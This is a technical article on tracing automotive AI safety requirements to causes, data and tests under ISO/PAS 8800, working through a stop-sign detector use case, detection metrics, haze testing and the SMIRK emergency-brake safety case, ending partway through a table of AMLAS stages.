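# Tracing AI safety requirements to causes, data and tests

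## What the links connect and what the standard asks for

An AI safety requirement is a condition that an AI system, or a component that has learned its behaviour from data, must meet so that the larger system around it stays safe. An example is "Detect stop signs in 95% of frames". From this sentence alone, a reader cannot tell why the figure is 95% rather than 99%, which accident the requirement should prevent, or what data and tests would show that a particular neural network meets it. Engineers supply this information through trace links. A trace link is a recorded connection between two artifacts, with a type such as "is derived from" or "is verified by". An artifact is any versioned item, such as a hazard analysis, a dataset, a trained model or a test log.

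For road vehicles, the rule on these links comes from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. The rule's terms come from an account of how accidents happen when no part has failed.

### From a gap in the data to a collision

Suppose a car's emergency brake relies on a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. The development team collected most of the training images by day, and few of them show people in dark clothing at dusk. This shortage is the root cause of the network's unreliable detection of such people. The unreliable detection is a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour even though nothing is broken.

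The weakness may have no effect for months. Then one evening a man in a dark coat steps out from between two parked vans. The poor light, the coat and the vans together form the triggering condition, the combination of circumstances that activates the insufficiency. The network draws no box around the man (the wrong output). A radar might still detect him. If it does not, the car fails to brake (the hazardous behaviour) and hits him (the harm).

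Every component in this story worked as its makers built it, so an inspection of the parts after the crash would find no fault. Engineers could intervene at several points in the chain. More images taken at dusk would address the root cause, and a cross-check against radar would address the wrong output. The maker could also forbid the function after dark, which would shrink the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. Each measure would lead to a different requirement, which would need a link to a different point in the chain.

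### How three standards divide the work

Carmakers had two relevant safety standards before ISO wrote one for AI. ISO 26262 covers functional safety. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) summarises this as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour, usually meaning random hardware faults or systematic errors in the system, hardware or software. ISO 26262 applies if the man in the dark coat went unseen because a memory cell flipped or a programmer swapped two image coordinates. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk due to functional insufficiencies, such as those caused by the shortage of dusk images, or to reasonably foreseeable misuse.

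ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes in its introduction a framework that adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends the ideas of ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies, with a causal model of where insufficiencies come from. The standards differ in scope. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on a proper awareness of the situation from sensors and algorithms, so it does not cover an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 does cover such a unit. For some AI technology, however, ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient.

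ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis or risk analysis. Vehicle-level engineers carry them out under the older standards and pass the results to the AI team as allocated safety requirements. Jama Software (2025), a vendor of requirements-management tools, adapted a table from the specification that shows what each level provides to the other. Under ISO 26262, the definition of the vehicle function feeds the description of the AI system's inputs, and the safety concepts are a potential source of allocated requirements. ISO 21448 provides the interfaces, the required functionality and the range of situations that the AI system has to handle. The AI team reports back the triggering conditions and insufficiencies it has found, together with evidence that the system satisfies its requirements. Because the requirements at the top of the chain come from outside the AI team, the team can follow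 ISO/PAS 8800 and still work from an allocated requirement that was wrong when it arrived.

ISO also lists the 2024 edition of the specification as "to be revised". In February 2026 the list of new work items from ISO (2026) included proposals for a two-part successor, still as a Publicly Available Specification, which is a lighter form of ISO publication than an International Standard. Both parts entered the work programme as International Standard projects on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the vocabulary of the new series. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to set general requirements for any AI technology and leave details on machine learning to later parts. Registration is an early stage, so people can only apply the 2024 edition for now. A companion report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been in preparation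 since June 2026.

### The tracing rule

ISO sells the full specification, but a free restatement of many of its requirements exists. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, wrote it for BSI, the British standards body, around the example of a traffic-sign detector. Richard Hawkins is a specialist in safety cases at the University of York and a member of the British committee that mirrors the responsible ISO subcommittee. By his account every refined AI safety requirement, meaning one that the AI team has made more specific, must satisfy one of two conditions:

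- it links back to a safety requirement allocated to the AI system from outside, to an assumption, or to a critical scenario; or
- it both addresses and links back to potential influencing factors or root causes of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions.

Both conditions concern backward links, which Hawkins says are meant to connect each requirement to the problem it addresses. In the pedestrian example, the requirement "detect pedestrians within 40 metres in 95% of frames" could satisfy the first condition by linking to a vehicle-level requirement to stop in time. The requirement "keep that rate for people in dark clothing at dusk" could satisfy the second by linking to the shortage of dusk images.

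The team must also argue that the refined requirements are reasonable for achieving the allocated requirements, or for preventing or mitigating functional insufficiencies. This is harder than linking, because a link records only that someone saw a relation between two items. The argument has to show that meeting a refined requirement would do enough to address the item it is linked to.

The "either/or" allows a requirement to conform without any link to a cause. A team can trace its 95% figure to the vehicle-level requirement and satisfy the rule without asking why the network misses people in the other 5% of frames. If those frames all show people in dark coats at dusk, the network has a dangerous weakness that the figure does not reveal. The duty to justify contains the same alternative, so it does not require a link to a cause either.

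Tracing a single requirement to the vehicle level, without naming a cause, is probably not a defect. A detection rate that engineers worked out from braking distances does come from the vehicle level, and a rule demanding a cause for it would mostly lead them to invent one. It becomes a problem when a whole set of requirements is traced this way. Other provisions of ISO/PAS 8800 work against this. According to Hawkins, the standard's objectives include a complete and consistent set of requirements, and it calls for a safety analysis of the AI system's outputs and, where practicable, of its architectural elements.

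The provisions on data are the most demanding. Teams must analyse their datasets for insufficiencies, the root causes of these, and their potential to violate an AI safety requirement. They must then write dataset requirements, which are checkable conditions on the training or test data that specify countermeasures, and ensure traceability between these and the AI safety requirements. If the analysis finds a cause that nobody considered when setting the 95% figure, that cause can still enter the record through the data. A later case describes such an analysis of a segmentation dataset.

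The second condition is also loose, because the word "potential" means that a suspected cause is enough. A link to a root cause is therefore a hypothesis, and an auditor needs to look elsewhere for the experiment that supports it. The phrase "root causes of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions" is also ambiguous. It could mean the causes of both, or the causes of the insufficiencies plus the triggering conditions themselves. The second reading makes better engineering sense, because a team can't remove the cause of dusk, for example, but can write a requirement for operating at dusk.

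No public extract of the standard defines "influencing factor". ISO's free preview of the published edition and its public sample of the final draft both stop at the end of the introduction, before the clause on definitions. The table of contents lists definitions related to root causes, errors and failures, and a subsection on classes of root cause, but no heading mentions influencing factors. Hawkins uses the term in restating the rule but does not define it. A workable reading is anything in the environment, the sensors, the data or the development process that changes how well the component performs. That would include both rain and a careless labelling team, so almost any link could qualify. A company that relies on this route would do well to write down how it interprets the term.

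### Burton's causal model

A link to a cause is only as useful as the account of how that cause produces a failure. Burton, then at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, set out such an account two years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. In a standard model from dependability engineering, a fault leads to an erroneous state, which leads to a failure. Burton adapted this model to systems that learn from labelled examples.

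In Burton's version, limitations in the training data or the model architecture cause insufficiencies in the trained model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose an insufficiency, and the model gives an erroneous output. A post-processing step, such as a plausibility check or a redundant calculation, can then prevent, detect or compensate for the error. He counts a safety-related failure only if that step fails, so that the error can lead to an unsafe action. For example, a network that misses a pedestrian in a single frame has made an error, but no failure occurs if a tracking algorithm fills the gap from neighbouring frames. Requirements on the network and on the system around it can therefore set different numerical targets.

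Burton applied the model to a pedestrian detector and listed error types with their insufficiencies, causes and remedies. Three entries show the pattern.

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Remedy during design | Remedy in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity of deep networks to minor input changes | Training on deliberately disturbed inputs | Robustness certificates |
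| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Under-specification; more behaviour than people can check | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False alarm | Lack of generalisation | Operating conditions that differ from the training data | None listed | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The first two rows describe the same visible error, a missed pedestrian, but they have different remedies, and the error alone doesn't show which row applies. If the real cause is sensitivity to sensor noise, a team that buys ten thousand more dusk images to fix the error will have a complete set of links to the wrong cause. This is the main reason to want evidence for a causal link.

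Burton recommends that engineers work along the chain in both directions, and he expects a team to need both. They can start from possible insufficiencies and ask what each could lead to, or start from failures found in validation and reason back to their causes.

### The safety contract and the measured failure rate

Causes explain why a component fails. To say how much failure is acceptable, Burton uses what he calls a safety contract:

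$$\forall i \in I.\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

Here $I$ is the set of all possible inputs and $M_S$ is the machine-learning system, including its post-processing. $A$ stands for the assumptions about the operating domain and the technical context, and $G$ for the guarantees on the output. For every input that meets the assumptions, the output must meet the guarantees. For the emergency brake, $A$ might include a clean lens, a speed below 60 km/h and a pedestrian within 40 metres, while $G$ might require a box within half a metre of the true position.

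Writing $G$ takes care. Burton's example of a superficial requirement is "detect a pedestrian in the road". It doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and through how much obstruction the system should see one, or how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate. How errors cluster in time matters a good deal for braking, and a later section derives requirements from it. The assumptions also need support, because $G$ need not hold for an input that violates them, but Burton sets aside the problem of how to support them.

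Nobody can prove the contract for every possible camera image. Burton therefore weakens it to a probability: among inputs that meet the assumptions, weighted by how often they occur in the ODD, the share that also meets the guarantees must reach an acceptance criterion $AC$. This would be a usable test if anyone knew how often each kind of input occurs. For something as complex as automated driving nobody does, at least not precisely, so he substitutes a quantity that a team can count:

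$$\lambda_{MS} = \frac{n_F}{n_A}, \qquad 1 - \lambda_{MS} > AC$$

Here $n_A$ is the number of samples in the team's measurements that met the assumptions, and $n_F$ is the number of those that broke the guarantees. The measured failure rate, $\lambda_{MS} = n_F/n_A$, replaces the proof. Calculating it this way assumes that all samples are equally likely.

An invented example illustrates the effect of that simplification. Take 10,000 test frames, 9,000 by day and 1,000 at dusk, and a network that fails on 2% of the day frames and 22% of the dusk frames. It fails 180 + 220 = 400 times, so $\lambda_{MS}$ is 4% and the system meets a 95% success criterion. If 30% of the frames on the road are at dusk, the failure rate becomes 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 22% = 8%, and the system fails the criterion even though neither the network nor the requirement has changed. A link from a requirement to a test result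 therefore also needs a link to the dataset used in the test, and an argument that the dataset's mix of conditions resembles the mix on the road.

Burton thinks counting failures is usually not enough. He would add tests of specific properties of the model, evidence on how many errors the safeguards catch in operation, and measures during design, such as better criteria for choosing training data. Even then, the step from the evidence to the claim is inductive, and he calls it a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible.

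### Why learned components make the chain harder to establish

With hand-written code, an engineer can usually trace a requirement to a design document, then to a particular function, and then to that function's tests. If a test fails, someone can read the code to find the line responsible, though people sometimes do this badly.

Developers of a neural network use training data in place of a detailed specification, which Burton counts among the specific challenges that machine learning poses for safety assurance. The network learns what a pedestrian is, including a person in a dark coat, only from the images and labels, so anything the collection team left out without noticing also shapes what it learns. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point, that a system's architecture and training data contain assumptions about the system,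 and its test data contain assumptions about where it may operate. A large part of $A$ in Burton's contract is therefore only implicit. For example, no document states that the developers assumed daylight, so nobody can attach a link to that assumption until someone examines the images.

Developers often fine-tune a general-purpose network for a specific task. Ullrich and colleagues point out that this changes the network's weights and makes earlier validation obsolete. A link from a requirement to "the pedestrian detector" is therefore nearly useless unless it names the model version, and each new version needs new evidence.

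Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs of safety for such complex systems at this stage. They even question whether formal statements about how influencing factors relate to one another are an appropriate goal, and favour a cycle in which developers explore the system's behaviour, observe problems and mitigate them. Burton puts more weight on causes, since a statistical argument about failure rates rests on some understanding of how failures arise. But he expects that understanding to come from engineering judgement and measured correlations, neither of which amounts to a proof, so the two positions are closer than they look. The realistic standard for a causal link is probably an empirical one, met when someone has changed the suspected factor, held the rest as constant as they could, and seen the error rate change.

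### Safety cases and the two directions of linking

Links can show that a car is safe only when someone assembles them into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. ISO/PAS 8800 relies heavily on safety cases. ISO acknowledges in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, so the specification offers principles for building an argument for each project. Hawkins builds his safety case in fragments as the work proceeds, using the documents from each phase as evidence.

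Such an argument needs links in both directions. The backward links of the tracing rule connect a requirement to the reason for it, and forward links connect it to the dataset, model or test that implements or checks it. For the requirement on dark clothing at dusk, the backward link leads to the shortage of dusk images and, through the vehicle-level requirement, to the collision to be avoided. The forward links lead to a set of new dusk images, the version of the network trained on them, and a test on dusk images that were not used in training. Without the forward links, nobody has checked that the requirement is met, and a team that lacks the backward links may not know whether an excellent test result matters.

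Links in one direction can also lead to new links in the other. Hawkins describes teams refining the requirements and the definition of the input space when design work, tests or safety analysis reveal something new. If the dusk test fails, the failure can become the source of another requirement with its own backward link. The AI team must also tell the vehicle-level engineers when the system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them for only part of the input space. Those engineers can then add a sensor, lower the permitted speed or take dusk out of the ODD.

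## A stop-sign detector followed from road safety to test results

In the use case for BSI, Hawkins follows the stop sign from the vehicle's safety analysis to a test in artificial fog. The detector is one of several information channels in an automated vehicle. A camera supplies video frames, and a pre-processing step evens out the light and removes noise. A neural network then draws a box around each sign and labels it. The vehicle stores the result with data from other channels in a database of nearby objects, which a decision component uses to choose an action such as braking.

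### From missed signs to three safety requirements

The chain starts with the number of missed stop signs that the vehicle-level engineers will tolerate per 1,000 miles of driving. Hawkins gives no value for it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the same example and suggest a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing the tolerated misses by the number of stop signs along those 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Engineers then consider the camera's frame rate, the number of detections that the decision component needs before it acts, the vehicle's top speed and its braking on a bad road. The outcome is three safety requirements (SR) for the detector:

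- SR1: it must detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- SR2: it must rarely detect a stop sign where there is none, with a limit of 99% per frame whose meaning is disputable.
- SR3: it must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR2 exists because a car that stops for no reason risks a rear-end collision. SR3 prevents a car on a motorway from braking for a sign that applies only to the exit.

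The document omits the intermediate figures, so nobody can recompute the 95% or the 80 metres from it. The following calculation is not Hawkins's, but it gives a rough check of the 80 metres. A car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², can stop within 80 metres from about 40 mph (64 km/h) if it starts braking at once. From 60 mph, the limit on many British country roads, it would have to brake at about 4.5 m/s², which is hard to reconcile with his condition that the vehicle stop comfortably. The 80 metres therefore depends on an assumption about speed, which needs its own link.

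The 95% is harder to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and the engineers tolerate one missed sign. At 50 km/h, the car covers the last 80 metres in just under six seconds, and a camera at 10 frames per second captures about 58 frames. A detector that misses the sign in two random frames on each approach satisfies SR1, and the car still has enough detections to act on. Another detector detects 190 of the signs in every frame and the other ten in none. It also scores 95%, but the car runs ten stop signs, not the one the engineers tolerate. SR1 would exclude this detector only if the 95% applied to each approach separately, which the wording does not specify.

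The pre-processing step adds another uncertainty, because it may reject frames that are too dark or too noisy. If it rejects one frame in ten and the network detects the sign in 95% of the rest, the whole system detects the sign in 85.5% of frames. Whether it meets SR1 then depends on whether the rejected frames are counted.

### Average precision and the overlap of boxes

Hawkins next turns the three safety requirements into a quantity that developers can measure on a network. His first machine learning requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for detecting a stop sign.

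The definition starts with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the network's box shares with the true box, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes of the same size are offset sideways by a third of their width, their IoU is 0.5.

As Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, explain, a detection counts as a true positive (TP) if its IoU with a labelled object exceeds a chosen limit, such as 0.5. Each object can match only one detection. Any other detection is a false positive (FP), and an object without a match is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

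$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of objects that the network finds. The network also gives each detection a confidence score, and engineers discard detections below some threshold. Lowering the threshold usually finds more signs but lets in more false alarms. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$ across all thresholds:

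$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Mean average precision is normally the average of AP over all object classes, but *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that the name is also used for an average over several IoU limits, from 0.5 to 0.95. MLR1 covers a single class and sets no IoU limit. A supplier could therefore reach 0.90 with a limit of 0.5 but fall short on the stricter average, so the supplier has to state in the test record which version it used.

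### How a detector can pass MLR1 and fail the safety requirements

Hawkins chose this measure because it combines recall, precision and location, which correspond roughly to SR1, SR2 and SR3. He warns that anyone defining such a composite needs to understand how it reflects the three. A counterexample, which is not in the use case, shows why.

A detector could find 92% of the stop signs before making any false detections, and miss the other 8% at every threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92 and counts as zero after that, so its AP is 1 × 0.92 = 0.92. Some benchmarks sample the curve at 11 or 101 points, which would give about 0.91 or 0.92. The detector passes MLR1 by any of these methods. But if each test frame shows one stop sign within 80 metres, the detector misses 8% of them, and SR1 allows only 5%.

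Raising the limit to 0.95 would exclude this detector, because precision cannot exceed 1 and AP therefore cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. But the higher limit would not ensure that the vehicle detects enough signs, because AP covers every threshold and the vehicle runs with only one. A network with an AP of 0.98 could still miss a fifth of the signs on the road if someone set the threshold too high. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* lists AP's lack of guidance on where to set the threshold among its weaknesses. Oksuz and colleagues also show three sets of detections with the same AP but quite different faults.

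The match with SR2 is no better. Precision depends on the share of detections that are false alarms, while SR2 limits the share of frames without a stop sign that trigger one. In an invented hour of driving, 360 of 36,000 frames show a stop sign. A detector finds the sign in 342 of them (95%) and raises a false alarm in 321 of the others (0.9%). It meets SR1, and it meets SR2 if the limit is one false alarm per hundred frames, but its precision is only 52%. On a test set where every picture contains a stop sign, the same network's precision could be close to 100%. The AP therefore depends partly on how many frames without a stop sign the testers include.

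For SR3, Hawkins recognises that IoU is not a distance. He proposes calculating distances from the video images and showing that an overlap too poor for MLR1 also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. That would show that MLR1 is no stricter than SR3. For safety, the engineers need to know the converse, that any position error above 1.2 metres produces an overlap that fails MLR1.

That may be difficult to show. Suppose the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box. If the box is about 3% too small in height and width, a sign 40 metres away will seem to be 41.2 metres away, even though the IoU is still 0.94. With an IoU of 0.5, the error could exceed 16 metres. A map, another sensor or a series of frames could correct the distance, but SR3 would then depend on that correction as well as on the network.

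The 2025 paper already contains most of a remedy. Paterson and colleagues write that a single value can rarely serve as a performance threshold for safety and that developers must consider several metrics. They propose choosing among trained networks by comparing them directly on SR1 and SR2, whereas the BSI version plots the networks' mean average precision. Developers could reasonably keep mean average precision for development and base release on recall, false alarms per empty frame and position error, all measured at the threshold the vehicle will use.

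Even recall counts all misses equally, although a miss at 30 metres leaves the car much less room to stop than a miss at 75 metres. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) therefore proposes a safety-weighted recall, which measures how much of the total danger the detector has found instead of how many objects. In the evaluation of another safety metric, *EPSM* (2025), the usual detection measures all averaged above 0.95, but the safety score for objects averaged about 0.7 and fell as low as 0.02, because the detector missed some highly critical objects.

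### Two readings of SR2

Under SR2, where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean either that the component must produce no detections in more than 99% of such frames, or that it must not report a stop sign with a confidence above 99%. Under the second reading, a network could report a non-existent stop sign in every frame at 98% confidence and still meet the requirement.

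Paterson and colleagues state the same requirement as a probability of less than 1% in each frame, so the first reading is almost certainly intended. A supplier who has only the BSI text could still build a test for the other reading.

The first reading is also less strict than it sounds, because at 10 frames per second, 1% allows six false detections a minute. The vehicle therefore relies on the decision component to filter them out. If the car brakes only after three false detections in a row, and each frame's error is independent of the last, it will brake for nothing about once in 28 hours. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Hawkins mentions trees and advertising boards that the network might mistake for a stop sign, and if it misclassifies a board in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A test of SR2 should therefore count distinct objects as well as frames.

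### Six environmental features and 1,728 combinations

The second machine learning requirement, MLR2, extends MLR1 to difficult conditions. The detector must keep its mean average precision of 0.90 over these ranges:

| Feature | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
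| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

Hawkins calls this a simplified list. Engineers would choose the features by examining the operating environment and the known weaknesses of the machine learning method, so the features count as influencing factors under the tracing rule.

One of his data requirements, DR5, calls for samples of "each viable combination" of these features. He does not say how many combinations there are, but the table gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728. His dataset has about 52,000 images, or about 30 per combination if they were spread evenly. But it also has 43 classes of sign, and covering every combination for every class would take at least 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 images, more than the dataset contains. Real images are also spread unevenly, and very few will show a badly damaged stop sign, half hidden by a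 branch, in heavy rain after dark. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to ensure in open environments because the number of combinations becomes large.

The number of combinations can depend heavily on which ones a team considers "viable". Suppose a team decides that glare occurs only in normal or bright light, and only with little or no rain and fog. This leaves 648 combinations, or 27,864 with the 43 classes, which is fewer than the number of images. But the rule excludes real conditions, such as glare from headlights at night or from a low sun during a heavy shower. Calling a combination "not viable" is therefore a safety decision. It needs a written rule and a list of what the rule excludes, since otherwise a team can meet DR5 by excluding combinations missing from its images.

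MLR2 doesn't contain the word "viable", and it is unclear whether the features should vary together or one at a time. Varying them one at a time gives only 16 conditions, counting the normal one. That would be manageable to test, but it would miss failures that occur only when two factors combine, such as fog and a half-hidden sign. A single image per combination satisfies DR5 but is almost no evidence of whether the detector reaches 0.90 for that combination. A later case covers how many samples are needed to support a claimed error rate.

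### What the German images can support

The vehicle is meant for British roads, but the images come from Germany. Hawkins doesn't name the dataset. Its size matches that of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a well-known public dataset. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) gives the benchmark's size as 51,840 images in 43 classes.

If this is the dataset, it fits the task poorly. According to its official page, *GTSRB dataset*, it is a classification set in which each image contains one traffic sign with a narrow border. A detector has to search a whole road scene, and SR2 concerns scenes without any stop sign, so these images can't properly test SR1 or SR2. The images in a separate set from the same source, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, contain zero to six signs each, but there are only 900 images.

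The training images also come in series of 30 pictures of the same physical sign. If this is true of the whole set, the 51,840 images show only 1,728 signs, which is by coincidence also the number of feature combinations. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for the internal test. If developers pick these images individually, nearly identical pictures of one sign will end up in both the training and the test data, and the score will be too high. They need to split the data by physical sign.

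The data requirements DR1 to DR4 have evidence of uneven strength.

DR1 requires images that are representative of the vehicle's own camera. The evidence is that the images came from a different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution. It does not address the camera's mounting position, which a footnote also mentions. Matching resolution is also a weak guarantee that images are representative. In *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a network trained on the German benchmark correctly classified 99.9% of that benchmark's signs but only about 77% of those in another set, CATERED. Differences in cropping may explain part of the drop, but they can also make images unrepresentative.

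DR2 allows only signs found on UK roads, so the team removes the German signs that do not apply. DR4 requires an equal number of samples for every sign in the UK's traffic sign regulations, but removing German signs does not add the British ones missing from the data. The 43 classes are unlikely to be enough, given that *Synset Signset Germany* covers 211 classes for Germany alone. The team also merges rare wildlife warning signs into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. The data are now balanced, but over a different list of signs from the one in DR4. This may do little harm to stop-sign detection, but to keep the record accurate, the team would need to either amend DR4 or report it as unmet.

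DR3 requires each labelled box to enclose the entire sign, including any hidden part. The team trains its labellers and checks a random sample of their labels. The rule directly affects MLR1, because a network that boxes only the visible half of a half-hidden sign gets an IoU of 0.5 against a box around the whole sign. If some labellers box the whole sign and others only the visible part, the measured precision will change even though the network has not.

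For DR5, the team records which features each image shows and finds too few images with heavy rain. It fills the gap with synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare, and simple mathematical models for fog. People then check a random sample of the generated images for relevance and accuracy.

The shortage of rain images is a plausible root cause of missed signs in rain, and the synthetic images are a countermeasure. But Hawkins reports no experiment in which the detector did badly in real rain before these images were added and better afterward. The separate dataset for final verification also includes synthetic images where real ones are unavailable. If the same generator made the rain in both sets, a good score might mean only that the network has learned the generator's version of rain. A modest number of real rain images, reserved for testing, would provide better evidence.

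The verification data have strengths too. People who took no part in development create them. They include extra images at the extremes of the feature ranges and, on the advice of domain experts, combinations of conditions that trouble human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

### The haze test

Fog is particularly difficult for the sensors on this vehicle, so Hawkins tests it separately. He wants to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. For this he uses a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, which mixes every pixel of an image with a uniform haze colour:

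$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C$$

Here $x$ is the original pixel, $C$ is the haze colour and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation level. At $\epsilon = 0$ the image is unchanged, at 0.5 each pixel is half haze, and at 1 only the haze colour remains. For each image, the method uses a binary search to look for the level at which the network starts to make mistakes. In the BSI example, the chosen network, Model 3b, keeps a mean average precision of 0.9 up to a perturbation of 0.5.

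Paterson and colleagues call their version of the curve illustrative, although it looks like a measurement. In the original *DeepCert* experiments, they tested six networks that classified small images of seven German speed-limit signs, not a stop-sign detector, and they measured accuracy rather than average precision. The best network in clear images was not the best in thick haze. One network, also called 3B, was slightly less accurate than the related network 3A in clear images (98.4% against 98.8%) but more accurate once the haze exceeded about 0.7.

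Haze hardly reduced the accuracy of networks 3A and 3B on one of the seven speed limits. Both assigned a picture of pure haze to that class, so they kept giving the right answer even when haze hid the sign completely. A robustness curve for stop signs could mislead in the same way unless the testers also include hazy images without a stop sign.

The method can also use formal verification, which proves that no haze level up to a given limit changes the network's answer for an image. Paterson and colleagues did this for 30 images on each of their two smallest networks, and the limits agreed with those from testing. The 2025 paper points to a different technique for object detectors, because their boxes must be correct as well as their labels.

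The use case does not show how the test result relates to the fog levels in MLR2. Those levels are none, low, medium and high, while the result is a perturbation of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues describe $\epsilon$ only as a proxy for the density of the haze, and they conclude that developers may argue that the detector is robust if 0.5 is above the level expected in normal operation. The comparison with a human driver also lacks support, because neither document reports how well people did on the same images.

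Engineers could roughly convert perturbation levels to visibility distances using the textbook law that contrast fades exponentially with distance in uniform fog, with visibility defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. By this calculation, which is not in either document, a perturbation of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away and about 86 metres for a sign 20 metres away. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a sign at 80 metres would have a perturbation of about 0.91, far beyond the level at which the detector stops meeting MLR1. So if "high" fog means a visibility of 100 metres, the published result suggests that the detector fails MLR2 at the distance where SR1 starts to apply.

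### Which links reach a cause

Hawkins doesn't sort his requirements by the two conditions of the tracing rule, but his explanations make it possible to do so.

| Requirement | What it links back to | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| MLR1 | SR1, SR2 and SR3 | Allocated requirements |
| MLR2 | MLR1 and the six environmental features | Allocated requirements and influencing factors |
| DR1, DR2 | The vehicle's camera and the signs on UK roads | Assumptions about the operating domain |
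| DR3 | Human error in labelling | Suspected cause |
| DR4 | Scarcity of some signs in collected data | Suspected cause |
| DR5 | The feature ranges in MLR2 | Influencing factors |

The performance requirement comes from the vehicle level and the robustness requirement from environmental factors, while causes appear only once the team examines its data. One might expect this division from a rule that allows either kind of link, although the data requirements fall under the standard's separate provisions on data. None of the suspected causes is supported by an experiment.

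Hawkins presents the document as a single iteration that leaves out some of the standard's requirements, and he expects a full project to revisit each stage many times. It would therefore be unfair to judge it as a finished safety case. Paterson and colleagues list open questions that include how to choose precise metrics and how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective. They also extend the example to installing the network in the vehicle, where a lighter software library stores its weights at lower resolution. Since this may reduce performance, they repeat the verification on the vehicle's hardware to show that the network still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3.

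If a detector cannot meet the requirements allocated to it, Hawkins allows the AI team to renegotiate them. His example is a system that has to operate only up to a certain level of fog. To adopt such a limit, the vehicle-level engineers would need it expressed as a visibility in metres that the vehicle can measure while driving, and a perturbation of 0.5 does not specify a visibility.

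## A pedestrian emergency brake with a public safety case

Unlike the BSI use case, SMIRK, an emergency brake for a simulated car, comes with a network that readers can test. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it in a two-year project with Swedish companies. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes the system and gives the whole safety case for its learned component. The researchers also published the code, the test records and 185 GB of images. SMIRK runs only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator, and they warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

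SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this falls below four seconds, the camera image goes to YOLOv5s, a small object-detection network with about 7.5 million parameters. If the network finds a pedestrian and a further check, called the safety cage, accepts the result, the car brakes at full power. The ODD is deliberately narrow, covering only a rural road in clear daylight with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

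The work is now dated. It appeared two years before ISO/PAS 8800, when ISO 21448 was still a candidate standard, and its network belongs to an old generation of detectors. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) both cite SMIRK, which shows continuing interest but not that anyone has reused the safety case. The method behind the safety case has spread further, and Paterson and colleagues report uses in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace.

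### AMLAS and its 34 artifacts

That method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed it at the University of York and described it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS divides the work into six stages and labels each artifact with one or two letters, from [A] to [HH].

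| Stage | Main artifacts |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements [A], operating environment [B], system and component descriptions [C] and [D], requirements allocated to the component [E] |
| 2. Requirements | Machine learning safety requirements [H], results of validating them [J] |
| 3. Data | Data requirements [L] and their justification [M], three datasets [N] to [P], record of how the team made them [Q], data test results [S] |
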